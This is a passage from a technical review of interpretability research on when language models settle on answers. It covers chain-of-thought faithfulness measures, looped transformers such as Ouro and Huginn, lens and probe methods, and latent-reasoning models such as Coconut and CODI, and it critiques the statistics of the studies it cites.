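Position is usually measured as a share of the chain's tokens or steps, so it depends on how much the model writes after it has an answer. Training can change that amount considerably. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a sister model of R1, increased its use of words such as "wait" and "check" five- to sevenfold during reinforcement learning. Counts also depend on chain length, because a long chain contributes more events than a short one. Qwen2.5 14B produced 24.2 mismatches per question and its distilled counterpart 14.7, so any pooled percentage gives Qwen2.5 14B extra weight. Averaging within each question first would avoid this.

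Relative depth is a reasonable starting point for comparing layers across models, but layers at the same relative depth don't necessarily do the same job. Scalena and colleagues got their best probes from the last layer in gpt-oss and Gemma, but from 90 per cent of the way up in Qwen. It is safer to search all layers in each model and report the best relative depth than to fix one in advance, provided that researchers choose the layer on separate data.

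The lens reads one token at a time, so its readings depend on tokenisation when an answer spans several tokens, as the invented words in ProsQA do. When Li and colleagues removed the answer direction in one case, the model wrote "impu" for "impus" and otherwise kept its sentences intact. Two models that split such words differently would give different readings even if they reasoned the same way. Lettered options reduce this problem but make searching the text less reliable.

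Accuracy is the hardest of the four to remove. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* repeated Anthropic's comparison of answers with and without a written chain on three open families. In Llama 2, reliance on the chain seemed to start falling below 7B parameters, and in Pythia at about 1B, compared with 13B in Anthropic's models. Because weak models often favour one letter whatever the question, the paper also corrected the measure:

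corrected score = (share of answers the same with and without a chain) / (share of letters unchanged when the options are shuffled)

Suppose that a weak model nearly always picks C. It gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought on 80 per cent of questions, and the same letter after the options are shuffled on 80 per cent. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a corrected score of 1. A strong model also keeps its answer on 80 per cent of questions, but it picks the same letter after shuffling on only about 25 per cent, because it follows the content of the options. Its corrected score is 3.2. The correction separates the two cases, but it also makes the score depend on accuracy, because the denominator falls as a model gets better at the task. This probably helps explain why the corrected score tracked accuracy closely (R² = 0.74) when the original had not (R² = 0.025).

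Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, propose a measure designed for comparing architectures. They corrupt one step of a chain, delete everything after it, and record how far the margin between the correct answer and its closest rival shrinks:

LD = (logit of the correct answer − highest other logit) / S

NLDD = 100 × (LD of the intact chain − LD of the corrupted chain) / |LD of the intact chain|

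S, the average spread of a model's logits, is meant to correct for differences in output range between models, but it is one constant per model and cancels out of the second formula. Dividing by the intact margin is what makes the measure comparable. This removes any uniform rescaling of the logits, but it doesn't fully remove soft-capping, which compresses large logits more than small ones. It also makes the score unstable when the model is unsure. If a margin falls from 4 to 3, the score is 25 per cent, but if it falls from 0.5 to −0.5, the score is 200 per cent.

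Models with nearly equal accuracy still had very different scores. On PrOntoQA, Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B and Gemma 2 9B all answered at least 99 per cent of questions correctly, but their scores were 20.6, 84.3 and −52.5. The negative score means that corrupting a step made Gemma more confident in the right answer. On GSM8K the scores were 96.7, 96.1 and 61.5, so the gap between Llama and DeepSeek depends on the task here as well.

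Ye and colleagues report that, in all three families, the influence of a step peaks 70 to 85 per cent of the way through the chain, after which further steps contribute little. Their table shows a wider range, from 63 to 100 per cent. For Llama and DeepSeek on PrOntoQA, the peak is at the last of the 16 steps, so there are no later steps that could show a decline. The design also favours late peaks, because the corrupted step is always the last thing the model reads before it answers, and a late error leaves it no room to recover.

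## Looped models, which repeat layers before writing

Nearly all the models compared so far run each layer once per token. A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times before it writes each token, so it could do some of the step-by-step work internally that other models do in their written reasoning. To locate an answer inside a looped model, researchers have to specify which loop it appears in, as well as the token and the layer.

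### How the loops work

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, introduced Ouro, a family of small looped models. The 1.4B version has 24 layers and the 2.6B version has 48, and both run the whole stack four times. If F stands for the stack and h(0) for the vectors of the input tokens, the hidden states after loop t are

h(t) = F(h(t−1))

Training scores the prediction the model would make after every loop, not only the last. A small exit gate also estimates after each loop whether the model could stop there.

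Huginn, a 3.5B model, loops the middle four of its eight layers. The first two and last two run once, and every pass through the loop receives the encoded prompt again. Users can choose the number of passes, which averaged 32 in training.

In the problem "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3", a looped model could compute 5 in its upper layers on the first loop and add 1 in its lower layers on the second, before writing anything. Looped models feed late hidden states back into early layers by design, and copying states back this way in standard models corrected many failed two-step recalls.

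Looping gives a model more computation but does not increase how much it can store. Zhu and colleagues trained small models to memorise invented biographies, and both looped and ordinary models stored about 2 bits per parameter. On nested arithmetic with 24 operations, a model that ran three layers four times was 92.2 per cent accurate, compared with 11.0 per cent for three layers run once and 34.8 per cent for twelve separate layers. This advantage may not extend beyond such tasks. Merin cites a study of models trained from scratch at equal depth, which found no reasoning advantage from looping.

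### Loops against written steps

Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, represent a problem as a graph in which each node is an operation and each arrow means that one operation needs the result of another. The graph's size is the number of operations, and its depth is the length of the longest chain in which each operation needs the one before it. They prove that a model can solve the problem with a number of written steps proportional to the size, or with a number of loops proportional to the depth. Adding sixteen numbers in pairs takes 15 additions in 4 rounds, so it needs about 15 written steps but only about 4 loops. If each of the 15 operations needed the one before it, size and depth would be equal, and looping would not reduce the number of steps.

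Their main result gives both kinds of model the same number of iterations, logᵏ n for an input of length n:

problems solvable with loops = TCᵏ

problems solvable with written steps ⊆ TCᵏ⁻¹

TCᵏ is the class of problems that circuits of depth proportional to logᵏ n can solve. If the higher class is larger than the lower one, which is a standard but unproven assumption, looped models can solve problems that written reasoning can't solve in the same number of steps. The result requires hidden states that grow with the size of the graph, and it allows a different model for each input length. Each loop recomputes every token, while a written step computes only one, so fewer loops don't necessarily mean less arithmetic.

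Written reasoning has an advantage on problems where randomness helps. A model samples its written tokens, so it can use them to estimate a large count from random trials, as an opinion poll does. A looped model has no such randomness until it writes. Xu and Sato show, under another unproven assumption, that written reasoning can approximate some counts and sample from some distributions that looped models can't handle with any polynomial number of loops.

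They also trained small models on four tasks. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Task | 4 loops | 8 loops | 8 written steps | 64 written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining 64 elements of a mathematical group | 0.8 | 100 | 0.8 | 100 |
| Finding whether two points in a graph connect | 95.8 | 99.0 | 81.0 | 100 |
| Evaluating an arithmetic expression | 99.4 | 99.7 | 47.3 | 82.5 |
| Edit distance between two strings | 72.9 | 90.7 | 76.5 | 94.8 |

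In models trained on one task each, eight loops beat eight written steps on every task, as expected from the theory, but 64 written steps beat eight loops on two tasks. The theorem applies when the number of loops grows with the size of the problem. Ouro always uses four loops, so the theorem doesn't predict how much hidden reasoning Ouro does.

### Accuracy after each loop

Merin had Ouro-1.4B answer 200 GSM8K problems directly and read off its answer after each loop. The table shows these results alongside those that Zhu and colleagues report for the same model on two general benchmarks, and for a version trained to reason in writing, which they tested on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems.

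| Ouro-1.4B | Loop 1 | Loop 2 | Loop 3 | Loop 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, direct answer | 6.5% | 20.0% | 22.5% | 23.0% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 55.2% | 71.2% | 74.1% | 74.3% |
| MMLU | 41.2% | 60.4% | 66.7% | 67.5% |
| OlympiadBench, with written reasoning | 2.2% | 59.7% | 70.7% | 71.6% |

The second loop accounts for 82 per cent of the total gain on GSM8K and 84 per cent on HellaSwag. HellaSwag involves no arithmetic, so the jump is probably due to the model's output after one loop being poor in general. The gain from loop 2 to loop 4 on GSM8K was 3 points (interval −1.5 to 7.5). Some of the direct answers may also come from memory. When Merin changed the names and numbers in 100 GSM8K problems, accuracy after four loops was 9.2 per cent, compared with 18.0 per cent on the originals, although the new numbers may also have been harder.

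Huginn gains even less from extra passes. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) told it to give only the final answer on GSM8K. Its accuracy rose from 3.1 per cent with 4 passes to 4.9 per cent with 32, and was 4.6 per cent with 256. With written reasoning, it scored 24.9 per cent under strict scoring and 38.1 per cent under lenient scoring. Merin got 5.5 per cent with 32 passes and no written reasoning, close to the paper's 4.9 per cent. Ouro-1.4B shows a similar gap, scoring 78.9 per cent with written reasoning. In both models, written reasoning raises accuracy on these problems far more than the later loops do.

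### Looking for an unwritten intermediate

The loops could still compute intermediate steps even if accuracy is flat, so Lu and colleagues looked for such steps in Huginn with the logit lens. They used problems such as 2 × 3 + 1, where the intermediate result is 6 and the answer is 7. If the loops worked as a hidden chain of thought, 6 should rise in the lens's ranking before 7. On the 67 suitable questions that Huginn answered correctly, the intermediate result and the answer both rose quickly in the first few passes, and the answer ranked higher. Around the sixth pass the order reversed in most examples. The researchers do not explain why.

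Merin overstates the original finding by summarising it as an absence of intermediate values. The intermediate value does climb, but there is no stage in which it comes first. The climb is also ambiguous, because the lens may favour digits in general once the model expects a number. The comparison token was the word "the", but a digit unrelated to the problem would have been a better control.

The lens also gave contradictory readings at different layers. It showed mostly numbers for the first three looped layers and unrelated words, such as "friendships", for the fourth. When the researchers passed the same states through Huginn's two closing layers before reading them, the fourth layer showed numbers and the first two showed almost none. They caution that hidden steps may exist in a form that their tools can't detect.

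Merin applied the minimal-pair protocol to Ouro-1.4B, using problems in which someone has a stickers, receives b more and uses c (for example 30, 30 and 13). The answer is a + b − c, and the model never writes a + b. Just before the last digit of the answer, a + b explained 0.6 per cent of the remaining variance in the hidden states, and a − b explained 0.4 per cent. When the story changed so that someone took stickers away, a − b explained 0.8 per cent and a + b only 0.1. The hidden states therefore carry a trace of the intermediate result that follows the operation, but it is much smaller than the 11 to 15 per cent found where a standard model is about to write a value.

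Even this trace doesn't establish that Ouro first adds and then subtracts. The model could have found 47 by another route, and a state that contains both 47 and 13 is enough to recover 60. Replacing the directions for a + b during the first three loops changed the written digit in about 4 per cent of pairs, compared with 0.3 per cent for random directions and 91 per cent for the directions of the answer. Merin considers it unresolved whether the model uses a + b. At the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any of the answer, the tests found no clear trace.

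### Reading the right loop

Some failures to find hidden steps may come from instruments that researchers designed for ordinary models. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, used a lens that estimates how a small change in one hidden state changes a later one. They averaged this effect over 1,000 texts and used it to carry a state forward before reading it:

J = average of ∂h(target) / ∂h(source)

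logits = W · norm(J h(source))

When the target was Ouro-2.6B's last state, the lens showed only punctuation during the first three loops. When each loop had its own lens, with the end of that loop as the target, meaningful content appeared by the second loop. Ouro seems to turn its state into something close to a word prediction at the end of each loop, and the next loop has to rebuild the underlying concepts. In Huginn, each lens worked only for the last one or two passes before its target.

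When read with suitable lenses, answers to harder questions settled in later loops. In Ouro, "Paris" was the top reading after one loop when the prompt asked for the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower. When the prompt asked for the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", only words such as "footwear" appeared in the first loop, and "Italy" appeared in the second. For 47 + 38, "eighty" was readable at the end of the second loop, but the answer settled only in the fourth. Huginn showed a similar pattern. "Tokyo" was readable by the second or third pass on an easy question, while the answer to the boot riddle appeared late and weakly. Each case is a single prompt, so these examples only illustrate when answers appear and can't be used to estimate typical timing.

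In a larger test, Zhu and colleagues asked Ouro-1.4B whether pairs of questions meant the same thing. Its answers after loops 2 and 4 agreed on only 361 of 1,000 pairs. They take this as evidence that later loops revise the decision, unlike in Qwen3-4B-Thinking, where a linear probe predicted the eventual answer with an AUC of 0.99. But random guesses on yes/no questions would agree about half the time. Agreement of 36 per cent suggests that loop 2 favoured one label and loop 4 the other, which could happen if the early output had a bias unrelated to the question.

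Looped models also require different interventions. In Ouro, researchers who alter a concept in one loop have to repeat the change in every remaining loop, or the next loop tends to restore the original. In Huginn, the encoded prompt, which re-enters at every pass, has the strongest influence. When Wang and Reid replaced it with the encoding of another prompt from the twelfth of 16 passes onwards, the output switched to the other prompt's answer every time. A single patch in the middle of the loops could therefore have no effect even if the model uses the information there.

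Depth also has two meanings in a looped model. Ouro-2.6B runs its 48 layers four times per token, for a total of 192, so "three quarters of the way up" could mean layer 36 in every loop or the end of the third loop. Both are worth reporting because, in most of the looped models studied in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026), each loop passes through the same sequence of stages as an entire ordinary model. In Ouro's later loops, the logit lens is therefore accurate at the start, less accurate in the middle and accurate again by the end, and the dip doesn't mean that the model has lost its answer.

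A probe's accuracy also depends on the loop. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, trained probes to pick the best of several finished answers from the states of Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6B model with extra reinforcement learning. At layer 8 the probe chose correctly 40 per cent of the time on the first loop, 56 per cent on the second and 63 per cent on the third, compared with 28 per cent by chance. Probes trained on loop 1 lost 11 to 21 points on loop 4, but probes trained on loop 4 worked nearly as well on loop 1 as probes trained there. The information seems to lie along a similar direction in every loop but to be weaker in the early ones. A researcher who trained probes only on the first loop could mistake the drop in accuracy for a change in how the model stores the information.

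### Predicting success 48 tokens into the reasoning

Kirin also tested whether Ouro-RLTT's hidden states early in its written reasoning predict whether its answer will be correct. The questions were synthetic logic problems. The probe combined hidden states from three layers in all four loops, using the first 48 tokens of chains that had not yet stated an answer. The first test covered 412 held-out answers, 45 of them wrong.

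| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Model's confidence in the tokens it wrote | 0.515 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned to read the text | 0.552 |
| Word-frequency classifier on the text | 0.641 |
| Proof depth and prompt length only | 0.686 |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.758 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large, fine-tuned to read the text | 0.770 |

The gap between 0.515 and 0.758 overstates what the hidden states add, because DeBERTa did as well as the probe from the visible text alone. However, DeBERTa's score fell to 0.523 when Kirin judged each chain by the first final answer it gave instead of the last, while the probe scored 0.777. Question difficulty also explains much of the probe's success. On 1,164 new questions, a baseline that included facts about the question scored 0.681, the hidden states scored 0.683, and the two together scored 0.734. The interval for the gain from combining them runs from −0.006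 to 0.109.

Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question controls for the question's difficulty. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74 per cent of 73 such pairs, but a word-frequency classifier did so in 75 per cent. The probe succeeded mostly on pairs in which the model would reach the wrong answer sooner, so it may have detected how soon the model would answer.

The result did not clearly transfer, even within the Ouro family. On the version before reinforcement learning, the probe ranked 57 per cent of pairs correctly, with an interval that includes chance, and on GSM8K it ranked 53 per cent correctly. As with David's probes, success at this task doesn't show that the model already has an answer. Looping also doesn't seem necessary for this kind of signal, since Kirin's probes for ranking finished answers worked on an ordinary 2B model too, though less accurately.

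### Two designs that differ in many ways

Ouro and Huginn differ in how many layers they loop, whether the prompt re-enters the loop, which loops are scored in training, and how they were trained, so comparing them can't show which of these choices matters. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) describes a wider split between designs with a few fixed loops and designs that train the hidden states to settle at a fixed point, where another loop changes almost nothing. Blayney and colleagues found that the hidden states settled in Huginn, Parcae (a 770M model) and a converted Llama model, whereas Ouro's kept drifting.

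How to interpret a measurement of answer timing depends on whether the model settles. If it does, researchers can run more loops and check that the answer stays the same. In Ouro, extra loops take the model outside its training. The 2.6B reasoning version's score on OlympiadBench fell from 76.4 to 39.3 per cent when it ran eight loops instead of four.

To isolate one design choice, Blayney and colleagues trained 140M-parameter models that differed only in the number that sets how strongly the state carries over from one loop to the next. A model with a value of 0.25 stayed stable for 128 loops after training with at most 16, while a model with a value of 1 drifted. No comparable experiment on answer timing appears to exist.

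The models are also small. Huginn solved only 19 per cent of the original set of three-number arithmetic problems, which Lu and colleagues then narrowed to the 67 they examined. Finding no hidden steps in a model that mostly fails at the task is weak evidence about whether a larger looped model that succeeds would have them.

### Models that reason in hidden vectors

Coconut and CODI train a model to replace written reasoning steps with hidden ones in a different way. The model feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input, typically for six steps, then writes an answer. Researchers can stop these steps early, much as they can cut short a written chain of reasoning.

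In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) tested whether models based on GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B need their hidden reasoning steps. On two logic tasks, PrOntoQA and ProsQA, the models almost always gave the same answer with no hidden steps as with all six. Comparable models that wrote out their reasoning needed 47 to 98 per cent of it to reach their final answer. The hidden steps did matter on school arithmetic. Dilgren and Wiegreffe then trained models that could answer immediately, after hidden steps or after written ones. On the logic tasks, hidden steps changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points compared with an immediate answer, so the advantage that earlier reports found for hidden steps probably came from the extra training data.

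The same contrast between tasks appears with a larger base model. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, applied Coconut and CODI to GPT-2, Llama 1B and Qwen3-4B. On CommonsenseQA, the models could solve most of the questions they ever solved within the first few hidden steps, while on GSM8K the number solved often kept growing up to the sixth. Stronger base models reached correct answers sooner, and the training method had no consistent effect on the timing. The measure counts a question as solved from the first step that gives the right answer, even if a later step would change it, so it probably makes answers look settled earlier than they are.

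Hidden steps need not match the steps of a written solution. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) tested CODI on long chains of modular arithmetic. When the modulus allowed shortcuts, usually only the last intermediate result could be decoded, in the final hidden steps. CODI struggled when each operation depended on the one before. In Xu and Sato's analysis, loops also save nothing over written steps in that case.
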